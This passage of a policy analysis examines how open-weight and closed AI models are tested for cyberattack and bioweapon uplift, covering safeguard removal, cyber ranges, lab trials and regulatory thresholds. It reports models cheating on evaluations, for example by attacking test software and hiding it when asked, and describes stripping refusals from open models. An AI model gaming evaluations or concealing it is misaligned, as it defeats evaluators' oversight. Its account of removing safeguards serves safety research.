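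OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after the extra training. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, an existing open model scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. It considered both findings when it decided to publish the weights.

Outsiders could check this reasoning only in part. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and could only suggest improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. One of the most urgent recommendations was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so nobody outside the company can tell how close gpt-oss came to the High level.

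METR also noted a gap in the definition of the attacker. The study's scope excludes cases where, for example, a biology start-up does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. This is one way a more dangerous version could reach people who couldn't make it themselves.

The comparison with o3 also went out of date quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved from 27 percent on hacking puzzles in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed since publication, but attackers can now use better tools and training methods on them. When tools and methods improve, the host of a closed model can test it again and restrict it if necessary. For an open model, a worst-case test before release has to allow for future improvements.

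### How much safeguards hide

OpenAI tested only the larger of its two open models in this way. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, examined how the effect of removing safeguards varies with model size. They used their toolkit to measure the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a released model and the same model without safeguards, in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

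They knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic weapons questions with correct answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. So they measured accuracy and compliance separately. Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science that a model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it tries to answer. They multiplied the two to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability.

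On biology, accuracy rose from around 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent. If compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent, the combined measure (accuracy times compliance) rises from about 0.03 to 0.52 for a model with 55 percent accuracy, and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for one with 85 percent accuracy.

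The gap therefore widened with size in both families. A regulator who tested only the released versions would have seen little difference between the smallest model and the largest. (The Llama model with 70 billion weights was an exception, because it complied with many more dangerous requests even as released.)

The pattern deserves more trust than the exact figures. A model that knew nothing could guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers, so the measure overstates the ability of small models, and the real difference between small and large ones may be greater. On the other hand, the measure can't detect whether a model that agrees to answer a dangerous question may answer it badly. Both families also had fairly simple safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals without training the models for dangerous tasks, so their results correspond to the second condition in the invented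 example, not the fourth.

The largest model, a Llama with 405 billion weights, was also hard to test because the toolkit needed more than eight H100 chips to remove its safeguards. The researchers had to write separate software and use a compressed copy. A small testing organisation would have more trouble with the largest open models of 2026, some of which are bigger.

### Worst-case testing since gpt-oss

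Few developers appear to have repeated OpenAI's experiment on newer models. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported this kind of testing before release.

Experts increasingly say that developers should test open models after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires analysing the harm it could do after such fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate this rigorously. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step, and they want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal workings.

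Z.AI, which helped write that framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This order gives testers time to run a worst-case test while the developer can still withhold the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone runs one.

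### Testing every model without safeguards

A government could avoid unequal results by testing open and closed models without safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.2 would then attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and a difference between their scores would reflect a difference in ability. The result would also remain useful if somebody stole the closed model's weights, since a thief could remove its safeguards, or if the developer later published the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests when they change how they release a model, and testing without safeguards at the start would complete part of that work in advance.

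The drawback is that such a test ignores protections that do work. A company that screens its customers, filters their requests and closes suspicious accounts would get the same result as one that did none of this. Its customers might have no practical way to reach the ability that the testers found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers find it harder to discover a closed model's flaws by running it, because of the host's controls and monitoring. (They may get around this by studying a similar open model.)

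The reply is that testers can assess safeguards in a second step. Dombrowski and colleagues cite their own earlier paper, which argues that AI companies should report safety results from before and after adding safeguards. The first result would show whether a model is capable enough to need safeguards, and the second would show how well they work.

Suppose a closed and an open model both solve 23 of the 40 networks without safeguards, so both cross the threshold. In the second step, testers attack the closed model with the same access a customer has. Each attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and the host closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, so an attacker with one account has an 18 percent chance of success. But an attacker with ten accounts has an 87 percent chance, so the testers also need to find out how easily a banned customer can open a new account.

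The open model would get no credit for filters or monitoring, but it could get credit for protections built into the weights, depending on how hard they are to remove. For now that credit would usually be small, because no method of deleting a dangerous ability after training both withstood attack and left useful skills intact in the experiments in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

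Testing in two steps is fairer than testing in one, but the first step applies the same test to both models only if "without safeguards" means the same thing for each. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for dangerous tasks and compared it with a version of o3 that had no such training. This suited the company's purpose because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to o3. A regulator with a single threshold would have to give the same training to both models or to neither.

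If regulators tested neither open nor closed models after further training, they would miss an open model like the one in the invented example, which stays at 19 until somebody trains it further. Testing both this way would be expensive, so a regulator could reserve it for models that come near the threshold with good tools and strong elicitation. How near would depend on the field, because the gpt-oss results suggest that further training can matter much more in biology than in hacking.

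The regulator would also have to reconsider any lower threshold for open models, such as the one Tse and colleagues favour. A lower threshold makes sense if testers examine an open model as released, because it allows for what people may do to the model afterwards. If the testers have already trained the model for the dangerous task, their results include some of that risk, and a lower threshold would count it twice.

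## Testing for cyberattack capability

The 40 networks in the blackout example were invented, but governments run similar tests on real models. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. The jumps prompted international warnings, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In June, President Trump ordered officials to build a classified cyber benchmark.

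### What makes a cyber ability dangerous

An attack on a well-defended network can require several separate skills. The attacker needs a flaw in software the target uses, preferably one the software's maker doesn't know about. Security researchers call this a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. This can be harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws only crash a program. One exploit rarely gives direct access to anything valuable, so the attacker also has to move from the first computer to others, work out how the network fits together and recover from failures, often over dozens of steps.

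A model that could carry out an entire intrusion without human help would increase the number of attacks possible. A criminal group with five skilled hackers can run only a few intrusions at once. If a model can replace the hackers, the limit is how much computing the group can pay for.

### How OpenAI and Google define the threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical, the company's highest cyber level. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened" critical systems in real use and turn them into working exploits. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

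OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below. According to Kovacs's *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026), Astra reached the Critical threshold after finding zero-days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3 as the company's first Critical model.

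The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold called "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe ...". Google measures this uplift against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline like the one OpenAI uses for biology.

OpenAI's wording is easier to test for, since a model either produces a working exploit without help or it doesn't. But it could miss a model that makes human hackers far more effective without replacing them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High level for this, because it depends on automation, and describes the Critical level as extremely high. Google's wording covers help to humans but doesn't specify how much is "sufficient". Before applying either threshold, a regulator would have to define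 its terms further, such as how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one has to be. OpenAI's wording may also change, because the company was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### From question sets to simulated networks

Question sets provide the weakest evidence. Testers give a model hundreds of questions about security, and a program calculates the share answered correctly. This is quick and cheap, but a model can explain how a type of flaw works without being able to find one. AISI started with chat-based probing in 2023 and moved to harder tests as models improved.

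Capture-the-flag puzzles, the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss, require the model to act. Scoring is easy because the hidden text that it has to retrieve is either right or wrong, and testers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. AISI has 96 such tasks, from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require ten years of experience in security. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit restricts how long it can work.)

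AISI also uses the puzzles to estimate a model's "time horizon". It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

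The puzzles have since become too easy to measure the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the lower token limit, and that GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The trend is also based on fairly limited data, since experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks.

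Tests on real software give better evidence of how well a model can find and exploit flaws. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Testers tell the model about a flaw, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full exploit. In July 2026 the best closed models reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. About six weeks later Astra scored 100 percent on the benchmark, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra scored 42.4 percent on another benchmark, ExploitGym, so ExploitGym can still measure progress.

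ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. To measure this, evaluators can let a model search current software for zero-days, which are flaws that nobody knows about. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, describes how the model found several in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular reported them all to the parties concerned. These finds are strong evidence of the model's ability to discover flaws, because it can't have memorised flaws that nobody had found.

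Finding unknown flaws in real software is a hard test to turn into a score. Testers can count the flaws a model finds and grade their severity, but they don't know how many exist, and the count depends on which software they chose. Once the software's makers fix the flaws, testers can't repeat the test on a later model. Finding a new flaw also doesn't always show that a model has a new ability, since GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws in Irregular's evaluation. The test can't become too easy, as a fixed set of puzzles does, but it is a poor basis for a numerical threshold.

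Simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges, are the best test of whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps the model completes on average and how often it completes all 32.

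### What AISI found in 2026

In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

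AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. The Wilson formula gives a range of about 11 to 60 percent for the true success rate after three successes in ten attempts, and about 31 to 83 percent after six. Chance alone could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since the earlier version never completed it.

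The token limit also affects the result. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. An attacker who can afford more computing than the testers could get further than the test suggests, so a threshold based on a range has to specify the token budget as well as the number of attempts.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened targets, so even ten successes out of ten on The Last Ones wouldn't show that a model had reached it.

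Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's first results on The Last Ones are consistent with this, as each model succeeded three times. But the argument shows only that Mythos Preview was not unique, which does not make its abilities any less dangerous.

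Scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that ran the test. In one case, AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems. That also takes hacking skill, but not the skill the task measures. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published scores, and a regulator would have to do the same, which makes even automatically scored tests slow.

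### How far open models trail

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. It tested two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and measured how much earlier closed models with similar results had been released.

AISI used 70 of its 96 puzzles so it could compare the results with those of older models. Eight of the 70 were expert-level. Each model had five attempts per puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. On The Last Ones, models had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens.

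| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 puzzles | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 puzzles | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then, so the last gap falls outside AISI's estimate of four to seven months. That estimate therefore describes the best open model rather than all open models. AISI also treats the results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. It can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going.

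AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the two estimates overlap and each depends on a few models.

AISI's estimate probably underestimates the open models' cyber capability slightly, because AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. The estimate also covers only cyber, so the gap between open and closed models could be quite different in biology.

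A gap measured this way also reflects only past progress. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched closed models from February, before the jump in April. If the gap had stayed the same, an open model equal to the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. But AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat that jump.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found mixed evidence when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview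 became the first model to do so. On ExploitBench, however, it did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws.

Comparing models' capabilities also leaves out safeguards. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for its tests, but the public versions have them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request. An open model could therefore be the most useful model for criminals even while it is several months behind the best closed models.

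Open models are also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 with V4-Pro, although the extra attempts would help little if the model got stuck at the same step each time.

The gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before a similar ability becomes available without safeguards. This works only if they have access to those models. If a company lets defenders use a new model two months after its release, a five-month gap leaves them three months.

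### The same skill in defence

The same model can help a hospital's security team or a criminal gang find weaknesses in the hospital's software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that the abilities that help defenders find flaws and automate repairs also help malicious actors attack on a larger scale. A developer that trained its model to refuse every request to look for flaws would therefore remove one of the model's most useful defensive abilities.

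Developers can try to separate defensive from offensive uses by task. When OpenAI released Astra, it allowed work such as reviewing code for security but blocked creating exploits, and it planned to give trusted users more freedom later. This is a reasonable compromise, but the boundary is imprecise. Defenders sometimes build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and an attacker could use one model to find flaws and another to exploit them. This approach also depends on the developer controlling access, because once the weights are public, anyone can use the model for either purpose.

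Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on timing. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Suppose half of the machines that are still vulnerable install the fix each month. If a gang needs two months to build an exploit, a quarter of the machines are still exposed when it is ready. If a model cuts the work to two days, about 95 percent of them are still exposed.

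Defenders have advantages too. A software maker has the full source code and can search it with a model before release, so some flaws never reach customers. Each later fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. In the long run the balance could favour defence, but organisations that can't install the fixes, such as a hospital with old equipment and two technicians, won't benefit much.

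A threshold could count attack ability alone or the balance between attack and defence. The argument for the balance is that governments want to prevent harm, and a model that helps defenders more than attackers reduces harm overall. Restricting such a model could leave everyone less safe, especially small organisations that can't get early access to the best closed models. Google already gives some weight to defence. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence could limit the damage if the weights were stolen.

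No test of a model can measure whether it will help attackers or defenders more, because that depends on how quickly thousands of organisations install fixes, how many of them use the model for defence, and what attackers do in the meantime. Developers could also argue that almost any model helps defenders more, and a regulator would find this hard to disprove before release. If the argument turned out to be wrong, it would be too late to restrict an open model.

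A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is therefore the better trigger for regulation. A regulator can consider the benefits to defenders later, when deciding what the developer must do. It could, for example, require the developer to let defenders use the model for a few months before wider release.

Even a test of attack ability has to assume some level of defence. AISI says that ranges without defences will no longer distinguish between the most capable models, and it is developing new ones with monitoring and active defenders. Whoever builds such a range has to decide how good those defenders are, and a model that takes over a network with ten-year-old security tools may fail against a network that uses AI to watch for intruders. A regulator should publish its assumption about defences and revise it as real defences improve. For an open model, the range should probably have the defences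 of an ordinary hospital rather than a large bank, because attackers can choose the easier target.

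## Testing for biological weapons capability

In a cyber range, testers can watch a model carry out an attack from start to finish, but they have no equivalent for biological weapons. They can't let anyone build a biological weapon, so they have to estimate from indirect evidence what a person could do in a laboratory with a language model's advice, which determines how dangerous the model is. In 2026 the two main kinds of evidence, written tests and a laboratory trial, seemed to contradict each other.

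### A lower and an upper threshold

Developers usually set two thresholds for biological weapons capability. A model crosses the lower one if it can help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the upper one if it can help experts create a new weapon. The lower threshold is mostly about how many people could cause a disaster, and the upper one about how bad the disaster could be.

According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give novices enough help to "create known biological or chemical threats".

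Anthropic revised its upper threshold in May 2026. The old wording described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach. A model that saved a competent team a year of work might have crossed the old threshold without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

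The lower thresholds are vague in a different way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, that could be anywhere from a hundred people to the full million.

### Written tests

As in cybersecurity, question sets are the easiest tests to run but provide the weakest evidence. A low score is still informative, because a model that lacks knowledge of the subject can't provide it to a user.

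Troubleshooting tests are harder. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker must say what to do about it. Scientists mostly learn this skill by working in a laboratory. The best-known such test is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). Virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to the internet but not to language models or colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. It beat 94 percent of the virologists (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

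Virologists score so low partly because of how the test is scored. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the answer counts only if the person identifies every true one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time would get all seven statements in a list right about 21 percent of the time (0.8^7), if the errors are independent. With 89 percent accuracy on each statement, that rises to 44 percent. So o3 may have scored twice as high as the virologists while being only moderately better at judging each statement.

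Developers still use the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the text-only questions, on which experts average 21.1 percent, on an open model released in November. But models now beat experts on the test, so it no longer provides reassurance, and researchers are writing tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. On another test, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence and worse when they needed an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work.

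In planning tasks, a person writes a plan for a whole project, and experts grade it. This tests whether someone can combine the steps of a project, which separate questions don't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports such a task. Biologists with PhD-level training averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Grading takes scarce specialists' time, and nobody can check their verdict by carrying out the plan.

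### Trials with people

A model's own score is a poor measure of how much it helps someone else, so researchers also run uplift trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran one entirely at a computer, with 57 novices and eight sets of written or programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

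The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

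Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, which together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. The staff gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the people judging their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

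| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and superforecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with models did slightly worse, a difference easily explained by chance. But it did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

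So the trial did not show that models are useless to novices. It came closer to ruling out a very large effect. With so few successes, it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate on the core tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had. (The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.)

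Five people completed the core tasks with no AI at all, so a threshold has to specify how large an increase in novices' success counts. If it required only that some novices succeed with a model's help, a search engine would meet it too.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Experts write the test questions in technical language and include all the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability. In the laboratory, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. But participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have improved their results.

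Novices also lack some knowledge that is hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

Like the blackout attack, a laboratory project is a series of steps, and help with one step does little if people fail at the others. If the models had improved only cell growing, by the amount observed, the completion rate for the core tasks would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 8 percent. A written test could show a large improvement on that step even if the trial detected no overall improvement.

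The models' own mistakes may matter more than any of this. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that hands-on work was the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56).

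People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41 percent is probably too high for the group as a whole. Still, the finding changes what to expect from newer models, because a model can't improve anyone's manual skill but can stop giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that held people back, and think a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

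### What a regulator should do when they disagree

A high test score and a weak trial result measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. A regulator should first find out why people in the trial failed. If the model misled them, the trial is weak evidence about what people could do with a better model. If they failed despite good advice, the result should hold for longer as models improve.

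Trials are too slow to run for every model. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a trial about every six months, with written tests for each model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which a few companies or a government could easily afford, but finding people who can run a trial is harder than funding one.

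A regulator could use each trial to calibrate the written tests. It would record the test scores of the models that participants used, and treat the trial's result as evidence about any later model that scores no higher. For example, participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use o3, and OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss generally did no better than o3 in biology, so the trial offers some reassurance about the release of gpt-oss. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because the participants were novices using ordinary models without specialist tools.

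This system works less well for open models. METR's proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, so it explicitly excludes releases that nobody can reverse. For an open model that scores higher than any model in a completed trial, the regulator would have to require a trial before publication or accept the risk. (If open models trail closed ones in biology by several months, as they do in hacking, a trial of a closed model with similar scores might already be finished.)

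A regulator with a risk threshold needs to translate a trial's result into an estimate of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts.

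### Caution without proof

Companies have often acted before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang's paper on threat actors quotes the company's warning that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

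The argument for caution is that releasing a dangerous model would do much more damage than restricting a harmless one. If it would do 99 times as much, restriction has the lower expected damage whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. No current test can show that the chance is that low for a model that outscores most virologists.

Inexperience is also a weak barrier to misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among themselves and their SecureBio colleagues. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

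Automation could lower the barrier further. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain requests into experiments. He points out that humans built it, restocked it and handled some of its breakdowns, and that nobody has shown that it would let novices do dangerous work.

The objection is that "we can't rule it out" is true of almost any capable model. o3 would have crossed a threshold based on answering questions, yet people using o3 and its rivals completed no more of the core laboratory work than people using a search engine. Every restriction also harms legitimate users. Filters block scientists, and a ban on publishing an open model keeps it from the hospitals and universities that would have run it themselves. A temporary precaution can become a permanent ban if the regulator never has to produce better evidence.

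Both arguments have merit, and a rule could accommodate them by setting a time limit on the precaution. A high score on a written test would justify filters on a closed model, or a delay in publishing an open one, while the government runs a trial. If the trial takes longer than, say, nine months, the government would have to justify the restriction again, so it could not restrict a model indefinitely on the score alone.

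The upper threshold is harder to test this way. Experts are more likely than novices to be able to act on good advice, but METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. For now, the evidence about the upper threshold is mostly written work and expert opinion.

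### Specialised biological models

Specialised models that biologists use to predict protein shapes or design new molecules matter here too, alongside general language models. They speed up drug development, but some could also help a skilled person design something harmful. According to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), developers release many of these models openly but sometimes withhold details for commercial reasons or to limit misuse.

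Withholding details may not protect much. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could rebuild three specialised tools. Each model received training data, a scientific paper or just its abstract, and 12 hours on a single chip. With only the abstracts, Claude Opus 5 matched the scores of two of the tools, one of which had never been public. Kimi K3, an open model, averaged 92 percent of the original's score on the other of these two tools when it had the full paper. The average attempt on the two tools cost less than $20.

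No model clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on it, but by looking up known proteins instead of designing new ones. The scores cover only one function of each tool, and the models may have remembered published code for the two public tools. The models also had the original training data, which a cautious developer could keep private. Even so, a government can't assume that people will be unable to get a small tool just because its developer hasn't published it.

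Rules for large general models do not cover tools like these. The type of chip used in the experiment performs at most about 10^14 operations a second, so 12 hours of training takes at most about 4 × 10^18 operations. That is less than one two-millionth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25, which applies only to general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover a vast amount of ordinary academic work.

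A capability rule that relies on the usual tests also misses biological design tools. A model that designs proteins can't answer a question about a failed experiment, and it would score zero on the American government's cyber benchmark. This is true whether or not its weights are public, so ending the exemption for open models would not bring these tools under the rule.

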